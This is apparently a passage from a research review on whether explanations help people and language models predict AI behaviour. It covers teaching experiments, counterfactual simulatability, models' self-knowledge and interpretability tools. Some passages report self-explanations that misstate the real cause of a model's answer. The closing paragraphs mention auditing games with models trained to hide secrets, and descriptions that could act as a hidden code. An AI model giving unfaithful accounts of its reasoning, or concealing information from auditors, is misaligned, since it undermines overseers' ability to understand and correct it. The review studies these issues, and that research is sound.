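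### Teaching people a task

Similar methods can teach people to do a task themselves. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught crowdworkers to tell apart five species of butterfly, three types of retinal scan or three handwritten Chinese characters. About 40 people in each group saw 20 images with their correct labels and then classified 20 new ones. Their answers were scored against the true labels, so the scores measure how well they classified the images, not how well they predicted a model.

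A program chose the images for a simulated learner that holds one of 100 hypotheses at a time and may switch to another when its current one is wrong. The program tended to choose images that were typical of their class and whose heat maps had small, clearly marked areas.

| | Random images | Random images with heat maps | Chosen images | Chosen images with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
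| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Heat maps and chosen images each helped with retinal scans, and combining them helped most. The differences for butterflies are small enough to be due to chance in groups of this size.

For Chinese characters, the full method did worse than random images with heat maps. Its fourth image was an unusual version of the character people had just seen, and most of them got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the problem was the simulated learner, which judged similarity by a network's features. They asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance, built a new simulated learner from the groupings, and rated by hand how easy the heat maps were to interpret. New participants then scored 65.4%. Because both the simulated learner and the heat map ratings had changed, the result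 does not show which one mattered, but it fits the earlier finding that students learn less from a teacher who represents the material differently than they do.

A teacher can also tell people which features are irrelevant. Suppose a classifier checks whether an image contains certain letters, regardless of their size and angle. A learner who does not know this may think the classifier treats a tilted A differently from an upright one. As with the loan rule, one sentence can rule out every hypothesis that depends on size or angle.

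The order of lessons matters too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to merge two sorted rows of objects and to sort an unsorted row. They understood better when they learned merging, the simpler skill, before sorting, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller parts. Ai and colleagues suggest that the first lesson leaves learners with fewer hypotheses to consider in the second. They also cite an earlier experiment with a simple game, in which explanations generated from machine-learned rules helped in some cases and did harm in others.

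### Teaching people when to rely on a model

A person who works with an AI model may only need to know when it will be right. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag chose examples to teach people this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Their simulated learner treats a new case like any teaching examples that are similar enough to it, and otherwise decides as it did before the teaching. Their algorithm builds the teaching set by repeatedly adding the example that most reduces the learner's errors. If each example's lesson is correct for every case it covers, the resulting set achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest error reduction possible for a set of its size.

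In the experiment, 150 crowdworkers, in three groups of 50, answered questions about short texts. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group answered nine teaching questions that the program chose. After each, participants saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and wrote down a lesson, for example that the AI was bad at questions about flowers. In this group, 25 of 50 drew the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in a group whose examples were chosen by LIME. But the LIME group did not see the contrasting examples or the word lists, so the choice of examples may not explain the difference.

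Participants then faced 15 new questions and could either answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing the AI's answer. The group taught with the program's examples scored 58.2 ± 3.4 out of 100. An untaught group that could see the AI's answers scored 57.6 ± 3.4, and the LIME group scored 52.9 ± 3.4. The taught participants did better than the untaught group on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they handed over (50.7 against 57.8). Those who drew the right lessons scored 9 points higher than those who did not, though they may have been more careful workers.

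### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In all these experiments, either the learners already knew the subject or someone else could have taught it to them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people something no human teacher knew. Their target model was AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, and their learners were four top grandmasters.

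The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains how the researchers used convex optimisation to find concepts in AlphaZero. Each concept is a vector, or a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero computes internally when it evaluates a position. Many of these vectors mean nothing to a chess player, so the researchers used a second network as a student and kept a concept only if the student could learn it. They also required that the concept be new to human chess. The grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

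The filter keeps a concept for explanation only if teaching it to a network can improve that network. This assumes that what a network can learn is a reasonable guide to what a grandmaster can learn. Testing that assumption would require also teaching players some of the rejected concepts.

All four grandmasters improved at solving positions that illustrated the concepts. This is encouraging, because they had little left to learn from ordinary instruction. But if each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Four players are also too few to set some aside as a comparison group, so practice with unusual positions could account for part of the improvement. Solving positions selected to illustrate a concept also does not show that a player will recognise when to use it in a game.

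### Novices, short sessions and selected test items

Most of the other learners were crowdworkers who spent only minutes on the task. Colin and colleagues' participants finished the whole experiment in five to eight minutes, and Yang and colleagues' participants made 150 predictions in about 15 minutes. An engineer who works with a model for months might learn to use explanations that are useless to a beginner. A simple explanation might also help a beginner but not an expert, who may already know what it conveys. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

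The short sessions also favour explanations that people can understand quickly. Hase and Bansal's students could not look back at the examples while making predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let participants refer back to the training images for this reason. A test a week later might produce a different ranking, since a rule in words is probably easier to remember than a set of heat maps.

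The target models were mostly classifiers, often with only two possible outputs, and some had flaws that were unusually easy to describe. Heat maps are well suited to showing that a classifier relies on snow, for example, and lessons about topics are well suited to an AI that fails on whole topics. Either method would have less to teach about a model whose mistakes follow no simple pattern. Testers also choose how often the model is wrong in the test, and a different choice can turn a gain into a loss, as it would have for Yang and colleagues. If studies reported participants' accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs, readers could calculate the gain for the mix of cases they expect.

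## Language models as learners, and models explaining themselves

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, whereas a language model can read an explanation and predict an output within seconds. Many researchers have therefore used language models as learners since 2023. The target models are now often language models too, which can explain their own answers in words. These self-explanations are easy to read, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

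### Explaining one answer to predict another

Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation of one answer helps a learner predict the target model's answer to a changed question. The full test has four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester changes the question.
3. The learner sees the original question, the target model's answer and the changed question. It predicts the new answer once without the explanation and once with it.
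4. The target model answers the changed question, and the tester scores both predictions.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to explanations that language models write freely. In one of its examples, GPT-4 wrote that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

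Their main measure, precision, is the share of follow-up questions that the target model answers as its explanation implies, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. On yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (correlation of about 0.02).

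Chen and colleagues did not test learners without explanations, so a precision of 80% is hard to interpret. In one control, they made the target model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. The measure can therefore detect a badly wrong explanation, but it cannot show that an ordinary explanation teaches the learner more than the answer alone.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) included the missing baseline in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark of yes/no questions on twelve topics such as moral dilemmas and harmful requests. The learner was GPT-4. For each new question, it saw the ten most similar earlier questions and the target model's probability of answering "yes" to each. It also saw explanations of those ten answers, except in the baseline. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation, including the target model's own reasons, and none improved predictions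 on average.

GPT-4 did predict better when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it could use a good explanation. But Mills and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard. They kept the question templates on which generalization was most difficult, and the test questions contained phrases that the earlier ones did not. The two target models were also small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

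### Results from 2026

Four studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with newer models: Hong and Roth (January), Mayne and colleagues (February), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June) and *Would this change your answer?* (August).

| Study | Target models | What they explained | Learners | Simulation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 | Answers to general-knowledge questions | GPT-3.5 | 31 points |
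| | | | GPT-4.1 | 15 points |
| | GPT-4 only | | 28 people | 2 points |
| February | 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes/no judgments, mostly about people described in data records | Five language models | 4 to 11 points |
| June | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Answers to questions about a passage | GPT-5 mini | 3 to 4 points for reasons given after the answer, 18 to 24 for step-by-step reasoning |
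| August | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B | Unusual behaviour in conversations | Five language models | None |

The February study is the broadest. Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. For most datasets, the changed question came from another real record that differed in at most two features. With 1,000 pairs from each dataset, explanations from all 18 target models helped on average, removing 11% to 37% of the learners' errors.

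Some results were much worse than the averages. Explanations removed 43% of errors on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where one Gemma 3 model's explanations increased errors by 30%. In 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the target model, all five learners were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but they count a pair even if all five learners were also wrong without the explanation.

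A target model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so even better explanations could not remove all of the remaining errors. The explanations removed 36% of the errors, and even knowing Qwen3-32B's most frequent answer to every question would have removed only 78%.

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but the leading commercial models showed no such trend. Size alone can't explain why the 2023 benchmark found no gain, since a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters had one of the highest scores in February.

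### What the learner can already see

Gains of 31 points and zero are easier to reconcile given what the learners could do without explanations. In Hong and Roth's test, the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. Explanations made them decline much less often. In one condition, the weaker learner answered 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them, and its score rose from 48% to 81%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

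On the questions the two models answered, explanations raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points on average. This probably understates the benefit, because the models may have declined the harder questions without explanations. But much of the reported gain clearly comes from scoring "I can't tell" as a mistake.

The learner in the June study apparently did not see the passage that the questions were about. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the learner guessed 1890. The target model's reasoning included the fact that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. After seeing this reasoning, the learner correctly predicted that the target model would give no answer. The reasoning helped by supplying facts from the passage, which a user who already had the passage would not need.

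This would also explain why quoting the most influential sentence raised the learner's score by 10 to 17 points, while naming only the most influential words changed it by about a point at most. Quoting three sentences helped more. But the gain was only about 2 points when a language model rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence.

Mayne and colleagues used a strict baseline in which learners saw the original question and answer even without the explanation. With Qwen models as targets, they also tried a looser baseline in which learners saw neither. Explanations from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, appeared to be the most helpful in the family under the looser baseline but the least helpful under the stricter one. This model gave almost the same answer throughout a dataset, so seeing any one of its answers helped learners a great deal, and a tester who used only the looser baseline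 would have credited that gain to the explanation.

Even the stricter baseline doesn't show why explanations help. Without explanations, the learners often predicted that the target model would change its answer when it did not. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced the figure to 20%. An explanation can prevent the mistake by showing that the changed features don't matter, but it could also do so just by making the original answer seem better supported, so that the learner expects it to stay the same. Adding a baseline learner that always repeats the original answer would help to separate these two effects.

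Hong and Roth found the opposite bias. Their learners repeated the original answer too often, and explanations generally made them less likely to do so. Both biases are plausible given how the researchers made the changed questions.

### How the changed questions are made

If a changed question is too similar to the original, the learner can succeed by repeating the original answer. If it is too different, the explanation may not help. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A learner that fully understands the explanation can still fail, because the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

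Chen and colleagues dropped every follow-up question that the explanation did not settle, between 41% and 47% of those their language models wrote. This lets them test whether explanations are true, but hides how often they are irrelevant. Their second measure, generality, is meant to compensate. It is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions, so an explanation that settles only near-identical questions scores low. An explanation could still score well on both measures while leaving unsettled most of the questions a user cares about.

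Mayne and colleagues chose the changed records without looking at the explanations. The explanations removed a smaller share of errors for changed records that were less similar to the originals, as one would expect of explanations that describe the model's behaviour near a single input.

Hong and Roth compared seven ways of changing a question. People who saw no explanation were right 82% of the time when the change only strengthened or weakened a word such as "some" or "most", but only 36% of the time when an "if" clause reversed a condition. One question in the study was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The target model said no, because Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight. The changed question added the condition that someone modified the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The explanation names conditions that have changed,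 so it is far more useful than if the tester had replaced "bowling alley" with a synonym.

The gain from an explanation is therefore an average over the changes the tester includes. Testers can raise it by choosing changes that the explanation mentions, or lower it by choosing changes that don't affect the answer. The fairest choice is probably the mix of inputs the model will receive in use, as in Mayne and colleagues' real records, but that mix may contain few of the rare cases that matter most to an auditor.

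### Unusual behaviour and capable learners

The August study looked for such cases. A program ran target models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. Another language model picked out unexpected behaviour, then tested possible causes by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, it made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model into treating the parameters as the limits of the range, although the code used them differently.

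For each test item, the learner predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a real cause if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it changed this by no more than 15. The false leads were plausible because the investigating model had selected them for testing.

The two target models' own explanations did not help any of the five learners. This differs from Mayne and colleagues' result because the causes of the behaviour were harder to identify here. When a model judges a patient's record, the possible reasons are the dozen or so features in the record, and naming the important ones is not very hard. In a long conversation, almost anything could be the cause, and the behaviours in this study were surprising by design. If a model had detected that parameter names were misleading it, it might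 not have made the mistake.

Step-by-step reasoning can miss such causes too. Given a list of 14 television shows, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* for a story in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the program moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times.

The study then trained both target models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations to explain their behaviour and cite supporting experiments. The new explanations helped the weaker learners but misled the stronger ones. To see how this can happen, suppose the explanations always point to a definite answer and are right 65% of the time, and every learner follows them. A weak learner that was right 55% of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, while a strong one that was right 80% of the time loses 15.

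Training did teach the models something about themselves. In another test, the researchers trained them to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a given edit would change their behaviour, instead of writing explanations. They became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, when it answered from the same conversation. Models trained to explain themselves also named the cause more often when there was a single clear trigger. The models therefore had some of the relevant knowledge, but their explanations mixed it with confident errors that a capable learner would have done better to ignore.

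Stronger learners also gained less in the other studies. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the three weaker learners were right 65 to 68% of the time without explanations and gained 11 to 12 points with them. The two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, started at 78 to 79% and gained about 5 points. Explanations also corrected a smaller share of the stronger learners' errors, less than a quarter compared with about a third for the weaker learners. Explanations that help today's learners may therefore add little for future ones unless the explanations improve as well.

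A strong language model has a further advantage when the target is another language model. Both have probably learned from similar text, so the learner can often predict the target's answer by answering the question itself. This may explain the baseline of over 70% that Poché and colleagues found without any explanation. The advantage is smallest when the target behaves unlike the learner, as Qwen3-0.6B does, or when the target does something surprising.

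### Whether models know themselves better than others do

An explanation may help a learner predict a model because it contains information about that model in particular, or because it makes a sensible argument that many models would accept. To distinguish these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

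| Target models | Errors removed by self-explanations | Errors removed by another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, too consistently to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's combined low pay, junior position, age and education. When the changed record gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models' predictions differed, and all five learners predicted correctly only when given the self-explanation.

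In the same table, though, the other model's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the effect, so most of what the learners gained was not specific to the target. The June study found a similar pattern for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the learner predicted Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two models' answers.

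The August study found no privileged access. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict how edits would change the behaviour of one of them. Whichever model was the target, it predicted its own behaviour no better than the outsider did. This result is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding if self-knowledge helps mainly when the outsider has little other information. Their outsider knew one answer, while the August study's outsider had trained on thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. But the tasks also differed, and an earlier study of planted hints found a self-knowledge advantage with the same two models.

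Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model to edit an input so that its own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the success rate rises by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, while the edited text stays close to the original. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because some edits, such as making a positive film review negative, would change any competent classifier's answer. A better test would use edits that change one model's answer but not another's.

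### Language models in place of people

Researchers use language models as learners partly in the hope that the results will also apply to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, treats a trained model's simulation gain as approximating how useful an explanation is to people, citing earlier studies that found the two positively correlated. The studies that tested both models and people as learners give mixed support for this.

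Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people (0.49) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.50), and GPT-3.5 did worse (0.34). In a second task, predicting which of two replies the target model would prefer, people agreed with each other so little (0.27) that matching them showed little. The participants also followed strict instructions to judge only what the explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for people and models to differ than an open prediction task does. Mills and colleagues found that GPT-4 broadly agreed with human evaluations in their benchmark, but with enough exceptions that they recommend using it alongside tests on people.

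Hong and Roth's comparison is less encouraging. Their language models and 28 participants gave the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The participants' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. With 100 questions for each of the seven kinds of change, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The participants had to guess every time, while the models could decline to answer, so the participants' 2-point gain is not directly comparable with the models' gains of 15 and 31 points. It is close to the models' gain of 2 to 3 points on the questions they answered. With explanations, the models declined less often and people's average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but the accuracy of their answers improved little in either case. For people who rely on a model's explanations, a large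 rise in confidence with hardly any rise in accuracy could be worse than no explanation.

A language model can help a tester choose between explanations if those that help the model most also help people most, even if the model does not copy each person's predictions. Hong and Roth's results give some reason to doubt that the same explanations help both most. Explanations helped people most, by 6 points, on questions to which the researchers had added background facts. On the same kind of question, explanations from GPT-4 helped GPT-4.1 least, by only 1 or 2 points, because it already did well without them. The differences in the human results are small and uncertain, so they do not establish a mismatch.

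Language models are better suited to rejecting explanations than to approving them. If a capable learner has plenty of time and room to improve but gains nothing from an explanation, a person who reads the same text is unlikely to gain much. If the learner does improve, the gain may depend on background knowledge or patience that people lack. When the learner already predicts nearly everything without the explanation, as on some of Poché and colleagues' datasets, a lack of improvement is uninformative, because a person who knows less than the learner might still benefit.

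Most of these tests use questions with one short answer. For longer outputs such as summaries, a learner could understand the explanation perfectly and still write a different summary from the target model's. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the learner to pick the real output from among several false ones. According to Poché and colleagues, later researchers who extended the test to generated text found that explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with tasks that depend on knowledge.

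### Explanations of what happens inside a model

Researchers also use prediction to judge explanations of a network's internal activity. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of some text. They based the score on the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. This simulation test, with a single neuron as its target, let them score far more explanations than people could have read.

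Newer methods describe the activity of many neurons at once, as a vector of numbers called an activation. A natural-language autoencoder has two parts. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A common score for reconstruction is

1 − Σ‖*a* − *â*‖² / Σ‖*a* − *ā*‖²

where *a* is the actual activation, *â* the rebuilt one and *ā* the average over all activations. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a description that helps no more than knowing the average. It has the same form as Mayne and colleagues' ratio, because both give the share of the baseline error that the explanation removes.

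A high score does not guarantee that a person can learn anything from the description. Two networks trained together could learn to use certain words as a code. Rewording the description might expose this. The description may also be true but useless for predicting what the model will do next.

The August study tested whether such tools help a learner predict behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a given edit would change what a target model did. It could consult one of three tools up to five times: a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its features, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model, and the result was the same with learners from OpenAI and Google.

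The tools influenced the learner's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The learner therefore had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near each other, and it could often do that just as well from the conversation.

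The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide a secret or an unwanted habit and an auditor has to discover it. A secret word is easy to notice when it appears in the model's activations but nowhere in the conversation. In the August cases, the cause was already in the prompt, so finding it among the activations did not single it out. The learner was also not allowed to alter activations and watch what happened, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.
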